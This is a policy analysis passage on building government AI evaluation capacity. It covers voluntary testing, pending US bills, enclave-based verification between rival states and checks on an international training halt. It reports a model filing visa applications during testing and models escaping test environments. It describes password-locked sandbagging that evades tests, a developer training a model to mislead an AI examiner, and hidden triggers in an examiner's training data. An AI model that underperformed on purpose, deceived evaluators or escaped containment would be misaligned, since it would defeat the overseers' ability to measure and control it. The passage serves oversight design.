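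Voluntary testing gives officials practice in three parts of oversight. They get access to unreleased models and learn which versions to ask for. They handle secrets that would be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. They also brief other agencies and report flaws in a form that engineers can act on.

Voluntary testing does not teach officials how to handle refusal, because the process ends when a company declines. They do not learn how to get a model from an unwilling developer, or how to answer one that says the model is unfinished, the laboratory is not secure enough or the request is too broad.

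On 12 June, ten days after the order, the American government applied pressure in another way. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented and notes that the restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) points out. The department later allowed release to certain trusted partners and then withdrew the controls altogether. Its announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), cited a new evaluation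 of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people.

Anthropic's testing agreement with the government was almost two years old by then. That relationship may have helped end the dispute within weeks, but it had not produced an agreed procedure for stopping a release. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

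Voluntary testing has provided no practice in handling appeals either. The order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company that thinks the NSA has overrated its model can complain privately but cannot appeal to a court or tribunal. Because the threshold is classified, the company may not even know how far above it the NSA has placed the model. This matters less while designation leads only to a request for access. Under a law that could keep the model off the market, the company's lawyers would challenge the benchmark in all the ways described earlier, and the NSA's evaluators would be answering such challenges for the first time.

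Detecting concealment is probably the hardest part of oversight to practise through voluntary testing, since testers see only what the developer offers. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had filed one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website during testing. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the company discovered the incidents in late September. A department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that no system had been hacked. Because Anthropic came forward voluntarily, officials gained some experience of receiving a disclosure but none of detecting incidents that a company conceals.

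The White House responded that notifying the government and repairing the damage were "not optional", but did not say what would happen to a company that failed to do so. The rule may still work for a while, because AI companies want government contracts and fear measures like the export controls. But if officials improvise penalties after the event, companies have little idea how to avoid them, and officials get no practice in proving a breach.

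Voluntary testing may also teach evaluators habits that don't suit mandatory oversight. CAISI needs each company's consent to test its next model, so its staff have a reason to be discreet about what they found in the last one. Discretion is useful when a security flaw needs fixing, but staff who have spent years avoiding offence may find it hard to start giving orders to the same companies.

### Whether voluntary schemes replace laws

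There is plenty of evidence that companies and politicians treat voluntary testing as a substitute for law. The June order explicitly excludes compulsory approval. On 29 September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary safety commitments. President Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

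OpenAI has also offered better testing as part of a trade. In June it proposed a stronger CAISI, which would become the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the same plan would write recent state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. People who want strict rules could reasonably worry that lawmakers would give up other protections in exchange for a respected testing centre.

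Yet legislators have been active during the voluntary period. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI after the first federal agreements. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the September accord legal force. By early December, three major proposals were before Congress or circulating there, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

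The best known is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. As introduced, it required developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, licensed private organisations to verify compliance, and let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend a model, even one in internal use. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the original bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on several of these subjects. The sponsors have since softened that restriction.

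| Bill | What it could take over from voluntary testing | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, and CAISSI's knowledge of what a competent evaluator looks like | Licences for private verifiers, emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Access to models before release, and the tests themselves | Government approval before an advanced model goes out |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Secure handling, and experience of working with developers' staff | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

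The bills could reuse much of what evaluators have learned about access and testing. The powers in the right-hand column correspond fairly closely to the gaps in the practice that voluntary testing provides, because an official who can withhold approval or suspend a model has to deal with refusals and appeals almost at once.

How much of the voluntary testing system a law would preserve also depends on whom it put in charge. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have written CAISI into law and had it certify private verifiers, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, argues that private bodies are more agile than a federal regulator. If CAISI certified private verifiers, its staff would mostly supervise other evaluators, using their own testing skills to judge the evaluators' work. A separate Senate bill from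 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing compulsory but place it in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department has long experience with nuclear secrets, but CAISI's contracts with AI companies would not automatically transfer to it.

Incident reporting might carry over more easily. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill's July text, counts four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require no harm. They include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, which would seem to cover an escape from a test environment. Companies have already written up such escapes for the public. They can currently choose when to disclose them, but the bill would make disclosure a legal duty.

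So the strong form of the substitution objection, that voluntary testing stops legislators from acting, does not fit the American record well. Voluntary testing probably did little to bring about the bills, either. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Erin Houchin, one of the act's supporters, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week. The summer's incidents seem a more likely cause than two years of mostly quiet government evaluations. A weaker objection, that Congress might have passed something by now without the accord and the June order, could still be right. Nobody can test that directly, and what happens to the bills next year will be only indirect evidence.

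Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which complicates the case for building capacity before the law. UK AISI needed about 21 months to assemble its technical staff, so a government that began hiring on the day the bill passed might be only three months late. In the illustrative calculation, a three-month delay in enforcement reduces the benefit of building early to 0.3 × 0.25 × 100 × 0.5, or 3.75 units, against a cost of 20. A long enough starting period can replace much of the early investment, provided that the legislature can wait and the government uses the time to hire. The 18-month wait would also leave dangerous models unregulated, which supporters of a bill prompted by AI break-ins may find hard to accept.

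## Showing a rival state that an evaluation is authentic

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will use an AI model that can solve more than half of a certain class of hacking tasks. An American company finishes a model, and the US government says it solves 40% of them. China has no reason to trust that figure, and the obvious ways to check it are unacceptable to one side or the other. China could run its own tests if the company handed over the model's weights, but China would then have a copy of the model. If China instead gave the company its test questions, the company could train the model to fail them, and the questions might reveal which software flaws Chinese intelligence knows about.

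States have no agreement for showing each other that an AI evaluation is authentic, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this kind of problem as one of three test cases for AI treaties. It sets three conditions: the model tested must be the relevant one, each side must be able to keep its secrets, and the test must measure the right thing. An evaluation is authentic if the right model was given the agreed test under the agreed conditions and nobody tampered with the result, even if the test was poorly designed.

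### Running a secret test on a secret model

The main technical proposal is to run the test in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign messages, and publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, which it destroys at shutdown.

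The proposal also relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from files. Changing a single number in a file changes its hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A company that publishes the hash of its model's weights has committed itself to those weights without revealing them.

Put together, the published designs would let the two governments run the test roughly like this:

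1. They agree on the code that will run the test and on what it may reveal, such as a single score.
2. The company publishes the hash of its weights, and China publishes the hash of its questions.
3. The enclave starts. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes, which is called an attestation.
4. Each side compares the list with the software it approved. If the source code is public, it can build the software itself and check that the hashes agree.
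5. Each side sends its secret file in encrypted form, and the enclave checks the file against the published hash.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the score, and signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, questions and code.
7. The enclave shuts down and the memory key disappears.

This works only if both sides can trust all the code, but the code that runs a model often contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

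Secret questions are harder to make safe. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, which could expose a weakness in the other country's army. The questions therefore need checking, and so does whoever checks them. They suggest using experts from neutral countries, or swapping parts of the secret test for openly developed ones to see whether the results change sharply. They present both as ideas for further work.

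A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement mathematically without revealing the data behind it, would in principle remove the need to trust a chip. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the leading methods still needed enormous amounts of computation in early 2025 and did not hide a model's architecture.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A signed score is not evidence about the model a company uses if the company tested a different one. Scher and Thiergart propose running the model in enclaves both during the test and in everyday use. The chips would sign the hash of the weights they load, and an inspector would compare it with the hash from the test. To connect the model to a declared training run, a verifier could repeat part of the training and compare the resulting weights.

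Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical. Developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release, and even the smallest adjustment produces a different hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest a signed version history that could show how much a developer had changed the model. The treaty would still have to specify how large a change requires a new test, since a little further training can sometimes bring out a hidden ability.

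*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes another design, which does not depend on the AI chips. A device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would hash all traffic in both directions and send the other state only the hashes. That state could later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to replay the matching requests in a secure facility, to check that the declared model gives the same answers. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of finding at least one.

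Cankaya and colleagues have designed this device but not built it. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The replay is a weak point because AI models do not always give exactly the same output twice. If the checker tolerates small differences, a cheat can hide information in them. Neither method can rule out a stronger model running at an undeclared site. Ruling that out requires counting chips and limiting training.

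### What the trials have shown

The nonprofit OpenMined, which makes the PySyft software for working with data that its owners do not want to share, ran an enclave test in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the trial as small. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing real secrets.

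*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Cambridge prototype that also covered the matching problem. The prototype signed a statement linking a model and a test to a score, and could then prove to a user that an answer came from the tested model. The team ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three public benchmarks. Their enclave could not use AI chips, so it produced about 1.8 tokens (fragments of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12.

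Fitting the model into the enclave also required compressing it. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the full version, run on an AI chip, scored 58.9%. That loss may be tolerable in a prototype, but an enclave can prove only that the copy came from the original, not that it is equally capable. Under a treaty that capped scores at 55%, the compressed copy would pass even though the original would fail.

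*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, in which both sides had confidential material to protect. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unused questions from the industry consortium MLCommons on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and OpenMined reports that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

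This enclave included an Nvidia H100 AI chip, and Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of such a system at less than 5%. The legal agreements and code reviews were a bigger obstacle than the computing.

A rival government would probably reject the pilot's arrangement, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code that ran the model. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. These compromises were reasonable for keeping a careless partner from letting test questions leak into training data, but China would have to guard against a hostile partner. The pilot also used a single chip, and the largest models need many chips working together.

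### How well the chips would withstand a state

An enclave's guarantees depend on the secret inside the chip. A government could try to extract it in a laboratory, bribe an employee of the manufacturer, or order the manufacturer to help. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips would withstand attacks by a government. Nvidia had not designed its enclave feature to resist advanced physical attacks, and the chips had not been tested enough in real-world conditions to justify confidence. If their flaws could not be repaired, trustworthy replacements could take several years.

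The UN Scientific Advisory Board also thinks current enclaves are unlikely to be secure against everything a state can do. Experts disagree widely about whether better hardware could solve the problem. The most optimistic estimate in the Board's brief is that such hardware would take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic is that building it is impossible.

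The nationality of the chipmakers makes this worse. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees fail if the cloud provider and the manufacturer work together. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so Chinese officials would have to believe that Washington had not forced any of them to cooperate. Inspecting a finished chip would not remove this doubt. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip's design and manufacture against a highly capable adversary.

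The two states could run the test on enclaves from different manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, and each could rely on the one it trusted. The second enclave would make the score harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal, because a state would have to break both enclaves to fake both results but only one to steal the secrets. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of breaking one enclave and an independent 5% chance of breaking the other, figures that Harack and colleagues use to illustrate the value of parallel checks. Its chance of faking both results would be 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, and its chance of stealing the secrets would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 24%.

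Testing finished models takes far fewer chips than monitoring everything a country computes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if tamper-resistant chips are scarce, states could reserve them for these tests. With so few chips to check, the two governments could examine each one closely and watch it from the factory onwards.

### A data centre that both sides guard

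Since physical access is the main danger, the two states could also guard the building together. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, probably in a third country, that both sides inspect and monitor continuously. Nothing would enter or leave without both states' consent. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if it feared an attack, and the site could have no outside network connection.

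One proposal for bringing models safely to the evaluation site is to install hardware at the developer's site that locks a finished model with two keys, one from each state. Even the developer could not use the model before the test, so it would have a strong reason to cooperate after spending heavily on it. However, the rival state could delay a competitor by finding reasons to withhold its key.

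Human examiners inside a guarded building could test a model much more thoroughly than a fixed list of questions would allow. They could try different prompts, retrain the model and study its internal signals. For each judgement, they would send out only whether the model complied, perhaps by raising a flag visible from far outside. Microsoft and Huawei already do something similar on a smaller scale by letting governments examine sensitive source code at tightly controlled sites.

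Examiners, however, will remember what they see. Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for governments or major AI companies for some years, or even making them live at isolated sites, though they think isolation is unworkable in most cases. Isolation would also make good evaluators even harder to recruit.

Harack and colleagues say construction could start now, but nobody has published a robust solution to the security problems the building would have. They treat its feasibility as one of the main uncertainties in AI verification. Guards also don't solve the matching problem, so the states would still need hashes or something similar to show that the right model had arrived.

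### An AI system as examiner

Two states could jointly design an AI examiner, which Scher and Thiergart call an "evaluations bot", and run it inside a trusted data centre. The bot could experiment on a model as flexibly as a person, but it would report only a verdict, and the states could erase the bot afterwards.

Scher and Thiergart expect that designing the examiner jointly would assure both countries that it contains no hidden instructions to leak secrets. That seems optimistic, given the UN board's doubts about verifying a model's inner workings. Each government would have to worry that the other had hidden a trigger in the examiner's training data. The developer could also train the model under test to produce text that misleads the examiner, much as a jailbreak misleads a chatbot.

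An AI examiner would probably need to be about as capable as the models it tested, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a sufficiently capable model may not be trustworthy. A more modest use of AI would be to search the test logs, as Inspect Scout already does in domestic tests. A mistake in that search would be easier to catch than a wrong verdict on the whole model.

### An authentic score from a weak test

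Suppose the American company trains its model to do badly at hacking unless the prompt contains a secret password. The model takes the Chinese test in a perfect enclave, without the password, and scores 40%. The hashes match, no secrets leak, and the signed result is authentic, but the model might score 80% with the password.

Harack and colleagues warn that even skilled people with full access might not detect this trick. As one check, they suggest training small models with the company's algorithm on known data to estimate how capable the full model should be. A score far below the estimate would be suspicious, but it would not prove cheating.

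As in domestic testing, a low score proves less than a high one, and this treaty would depend on low scores. Scher and Thiergart say it may be impossible to prove that a test has elicited the full capabilities of a sufficiently advanced system.

A developer could also stay within the letter of the agreement by connecting several models, each below the limit, into a stronger system. Giving a model better tools could have a similar effect, and neither change would alter the hash of any model's weights. The limit would have to apply to whole systems, and inspectors would need to know how the developer built each one.

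Secrecy can make a test less reliable. If the enclave releases only a score, nobody can read the logs to find an error that lowered it, like the misnamed file in the joint testing exercise. AVERI avoided this problem in the Google pilot because its staff could read and judge the answers. An American company would be unlikely to let Chinese officials read a successful attack, so the logs would have to stay inside the enclave or the guarded building, where an examiner accepted by both sides could read them.

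### What domestic testing can supply

| What the treaty needs | Time needed, as estimated by Scher and Thiergart in 2024 | What states could reuse | What they would have to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | 1 to 4 years | Hashing and signed records | Enclaves for large models in everyday use |
| Secrecy for the model and the questions | 1 to 4 years | PySyft and single-chip enclaves | Chips that resist a state's physical attacks |
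| A data centre both sides trust | 1 to 6 years | Experience of running secure test sites | The building, joint guards and an agreement with the host country |
| Proof that the test drew out the model's full ability | 1 to 5 years, and perhaps never | Evaluators' skill at elicitation | Methods that work when the developer is hiding something |

Existing evaluation software is well suited to use between rival states, since the attestation could cover an agreed version of Inspect. Countries are also developing methods for protecting secrets in domestic evaluations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes an American project that uses PySyft, and NIST expects the project's results to inform voluntary standards. In October 2026, UK AISI described recent security improvements to its own evaluations and the work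 that remained.

The 2026 pilot tested only a model's answers to prompts. Hacking tests would need more adaptation, because the agent's whole practice network would have to sit inside the protected area.

Evaluators would also have to change some habits. Scher and Thiergart observe that outside testing relies almost entirely on trust that the developer is not acting as an adversary. An evaluator who is used to asking a company's engineers why a tool has failed would have to consider that they might have broken it deliberately.

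Much of the software and some of the skills built for one use of evaluation capacity also serve others, but the hardware and buildings mostly do not. A government that waits for a treaty before starting on the hardware and buildings could face years of delay, even if its domestic testing is excellent. Some of the work requires no treaty partner. Harack and colleagues recommend developing the verification systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them, while each state keeps some of its own test questions secret.

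## What an international halt would need from evaluation

In an international halt, states would agree to stop developing AI beyond some limit, whereas an agreement that only limited the use of models with strong hacking abilities would still let companies build them. Under the published plans, inspectors would find out whether training had stopped mainly by counting chips and talking to people. The plans therefore give little support to the claim that a halt could not be verified without evaluation capacity. Tests matter more for decisions such as when to start a halt and when it may end.

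### The July 2026 appeal

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which is reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, although by one count only about 4% of the staff at those two companies and Google DeepMind had signed it.

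The statement does not yet call for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy specialist who had spoken to many of the signatories and said they wanted the option of a slowdown, with a third party to support it. This is the option-value argument applied to a halt. The statement refers to testing only indirectly, by mentioning existing work to monitor the release of new models.

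The White House does not appear to have answered the statement directly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down, and President Trump rejected such calls. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China that the United States has to win.

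Trump has nevertheless agreed to talk to China about AI. *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments decided at a September summit to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The two leaders also agreed to keep people in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither government has promised to slow down or to let the other inspect anything.

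### How inspectors would check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a detailed draft treaty for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. Their draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

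Inspectors would start by finding the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and Thiergart, researchers at MIRI, would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, because a developer can spread one training run over many small sites. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

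Inspectors would count the chips at the declared sites and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They might eventually be able to check a chip's location remotely, by measuring how quickly it responds to servers in known places. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so visits are safer for now.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Under compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of all its chips' work, and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run. MIRI researchers estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, or about 280,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a banned run could fit into an unexplained 4%. At a site with 100,000 chips, it could fit into 0.4%. The accounts would have to be very accurate,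 and inspectors would also have to add up the unexplained hours across months and sites.

An operator could lie in the register. To catch this, inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. They could also restrict the cables between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside, which would be enough for answering text questions but not for splitting a large training run across groups. This works well against the largest runs. Under the draft treaty's low limit, however, 128 H100s could complete a banned run in about three months, so the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would need other checks.

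The draft also relies on whistleblowers. It bans retaliation against them and offers them and their families asylum. If there is credible evidence against a site, inspectors can demand entry within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the treaty's governing council must approve each of these inspections by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, and the other would have to fall back on its intelligence services.

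### Six layers and their weaknesses

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues organise methods like these into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, and the others would serve as backups if it failed.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps records of its own work | A state may not trust the manufacturer, and older chips may need replacing |
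| Network taps | A separate device reads the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips are working | Needs trusted computers to check the declared work, and has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
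| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on them, while the three layers that rely on people could begin with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart say that most of their methods need years of development, but they think physical access to data centres can often replace the missing technology. Verifying a halt agreed next year would therefore depend mainly on site visits, informers and spies.

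Informers are much more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each person in a secret project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, a project with 100 people has an 87% chance of exposure, and one with 10 people has an 18% chance. A banned training run on thousands of chips probably needs a large staff, but a few researchers could work on a better training method in secret.

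The six layers are also an imperfect fit for the draft treaty. Baker and colleagues designed them to oversee the use of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months could do about ten times as much training as the draft allows, so a training run could be well over the limit and still be smaller than any the layers were designed to detect.

Model tests have a limited role in this scheme. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared models and their outputs came from the declared work, checking that declared models have the properties the rules require, accounting for the use of known data centres, and making sure there are no hidden ones. Only the second task involves evaluation, and a simple ban on large training runs hardly needs it. An inspector who finds 10,000 undeclared chips training a model can tell that the operator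 has broken the ban without testing the model.

### A limit in compute or a limit in capability

A treaty could instead ban models that are too capable, regardless of how much computation went into them. The MIRI researchers would prefer this in principle, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Inspectors can check a planned run against a compute limit before it starts, but they can't check a capability limit until the model exists, and by then its owner may be able to use it or someone may steal it.

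The weakness of a compute limit is that developers keep learning to do more with less. The draft's authors cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit needed to keep capability constant for *t* years is

limit after *t* years = 10^24 / 3^*t*.

After about 4.2 years it would have to fall to 10^22. Sixteen H100s can do that much training in a week, and the draft lets anyone own 16 without inspection. A breakthrough as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would cut the 4.2 years to 2.4 if it came at the start of a halt. The transformer reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

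This is why the draft also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, a step it describes as regrettable but necessary. If the ban slowed progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, reaching the same point would take about 18 years. The ban would also be the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because people can come up with good ideas without a data centre. The estimate of three may be out of date, because AI now does much of the programming behind AI research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

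A capability limit avoids this problem, because a model that passes the limit is illegal no matter how cheaply its developer trained it. It also leaves people free to train large models that are harmless. But it is only as good as the tests. Suppose a treaty bans any model that can solve more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and testers elicit only 80% of a model's true success rate. Then

effective limit = legal limit / share elicited = 50% / 0.8 = 62.5%.

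A model that can solve 60% of the tasks would score 48% and pass. Developers would also have a strong reason to keep the elicited share low, for example by training a model to underperform. Poor elicitation does not weaken a compute limit in this way, because the number of operations in a training run does not depend on how well anybody tests the model.

The draft treaty combines the two approaches by setting a limit on computation and using tests to revise it. Its technical body can test any legally trained and declared model to help decide whether the limit should change. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly proposes an international agency that could lower a compute limit as algorithms improve. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can tighten the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it. If the two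 governments disagreed about what the test results showed, as American and Soviet scientists did about seismic data in 1959, the old limit would return.

### Six decisions that tests could inform

Besides verifying a halt, governments would have to make six decisions about it, which the table lists from the least to the most dependent on good tests. This order applies if the limit is set in terms of compute. If it were set in terms of capability, choosing the limit would move close to the bottom of the table.

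| Decision | Other evidence that governments could use |
|---|---|
| Where to set the limit | Experience with existing models, plus a wide safety margin |
| Which research to exempt | The training code and data |
| When to start a halt | Accidents, expert opinion, signs that AI is automating AI research |
| Whether anyone is making progress with little computation | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence |
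| Which existing models may stay in use | Records of misuse and accidents |
| When the halt may end | Theory and expert agreement, which themselves depend on experiments |

Without good tests, a cautious government can still limit compute by setting the limit very low. The draft treaty's limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. A limit this low would ban a lot of training that is probably harmless. Better tests would help negotiators find a higher limit that is still safe, which might make the treaty easier to accept.

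Exemptions depend slightly more on testing. The draft allows carve-outs for work such as medical AI and self-driving cars. For ordinary runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, inspectors would read the training code to check that it used only approved techniques, which is mainly a job for software engineers. But the treaty's technical body could let an exempt project exceed the main limit, and someone would then have to test whether, for example, a medical model had also become good at writing AI software.

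Governments could start a halt without any test result, as last summer suggests. According to Nolan, the July appeal followed widespread alarm over the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in took place during a test, but the damage caused the alarm, not the test score. Waiting for accidents is still a poor plan, because the next one might be much worse. The MIRI researchers conclude that governments should stop early because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Most people who want only the option of a halt, however, will need an agreed warning sign, and a test of how well AI can do AI research is an obvious candidate.

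Chip inspections cannot detect progress that comes from better training methods. The draft's technical body could look for such progress by testing legally trained models every year. If a model trained with 10^23 operations does as well as one that needed 3 × 10^23 when the halt began, training has become three times as efficient, and the limit on training compute should fall by the same factor. The testers would have to keep their elicitation constant, or an improvement in their own methods would look like progress in training. But cheaters would not submit their best models. To find the cheaters, inspectors would have to interview researchers at the top AI companies, who number about 5,000 by the draft's estimate.

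A halt on training would leave existing models running. Power meters and network taps may show that a data centre is answering questions rather than training a model, but the answers might still help someone design a weapon or a better AI. In August 2025 the MIRI researchers thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much. That judgement now looks out of date, given how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes. If a halt began today, existing models could already do part of the research it is meant to stop, and governments would need tests to decide which models to restrict. They would also have to repeat the tests as elicitation improved. If a model's weights are already public, governments can use tests to judge how worried they should be, but they have no practical way to withdraw the model.

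The decision to end a halt depends most on tests. The draft suggests several possible conditions: a field of alignment research with years of proven success, agreement among experts on methods that work, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. Counting chips doesn't help judge the first two. Experts would need evidence that a model more capable than any existing one would behave safely, but the halt would prevent anyone from building such a model to test, so they would have to reason from weaker models. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July statement wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

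Governments could bring about the disaster the halt was meant to prevent if they ended it too early, and they would give up the benefits of better AI, possibly for decades, if they kept it too long. They might also end it without good evidence. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that leaders who feared a secret project elsewhere might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

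## How quickly evaluation methods go out of date

At the present pace of AI development, existing tests quickly lose much of their value. They would keep it if states halted development, because few stronger models would appear. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all of them, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

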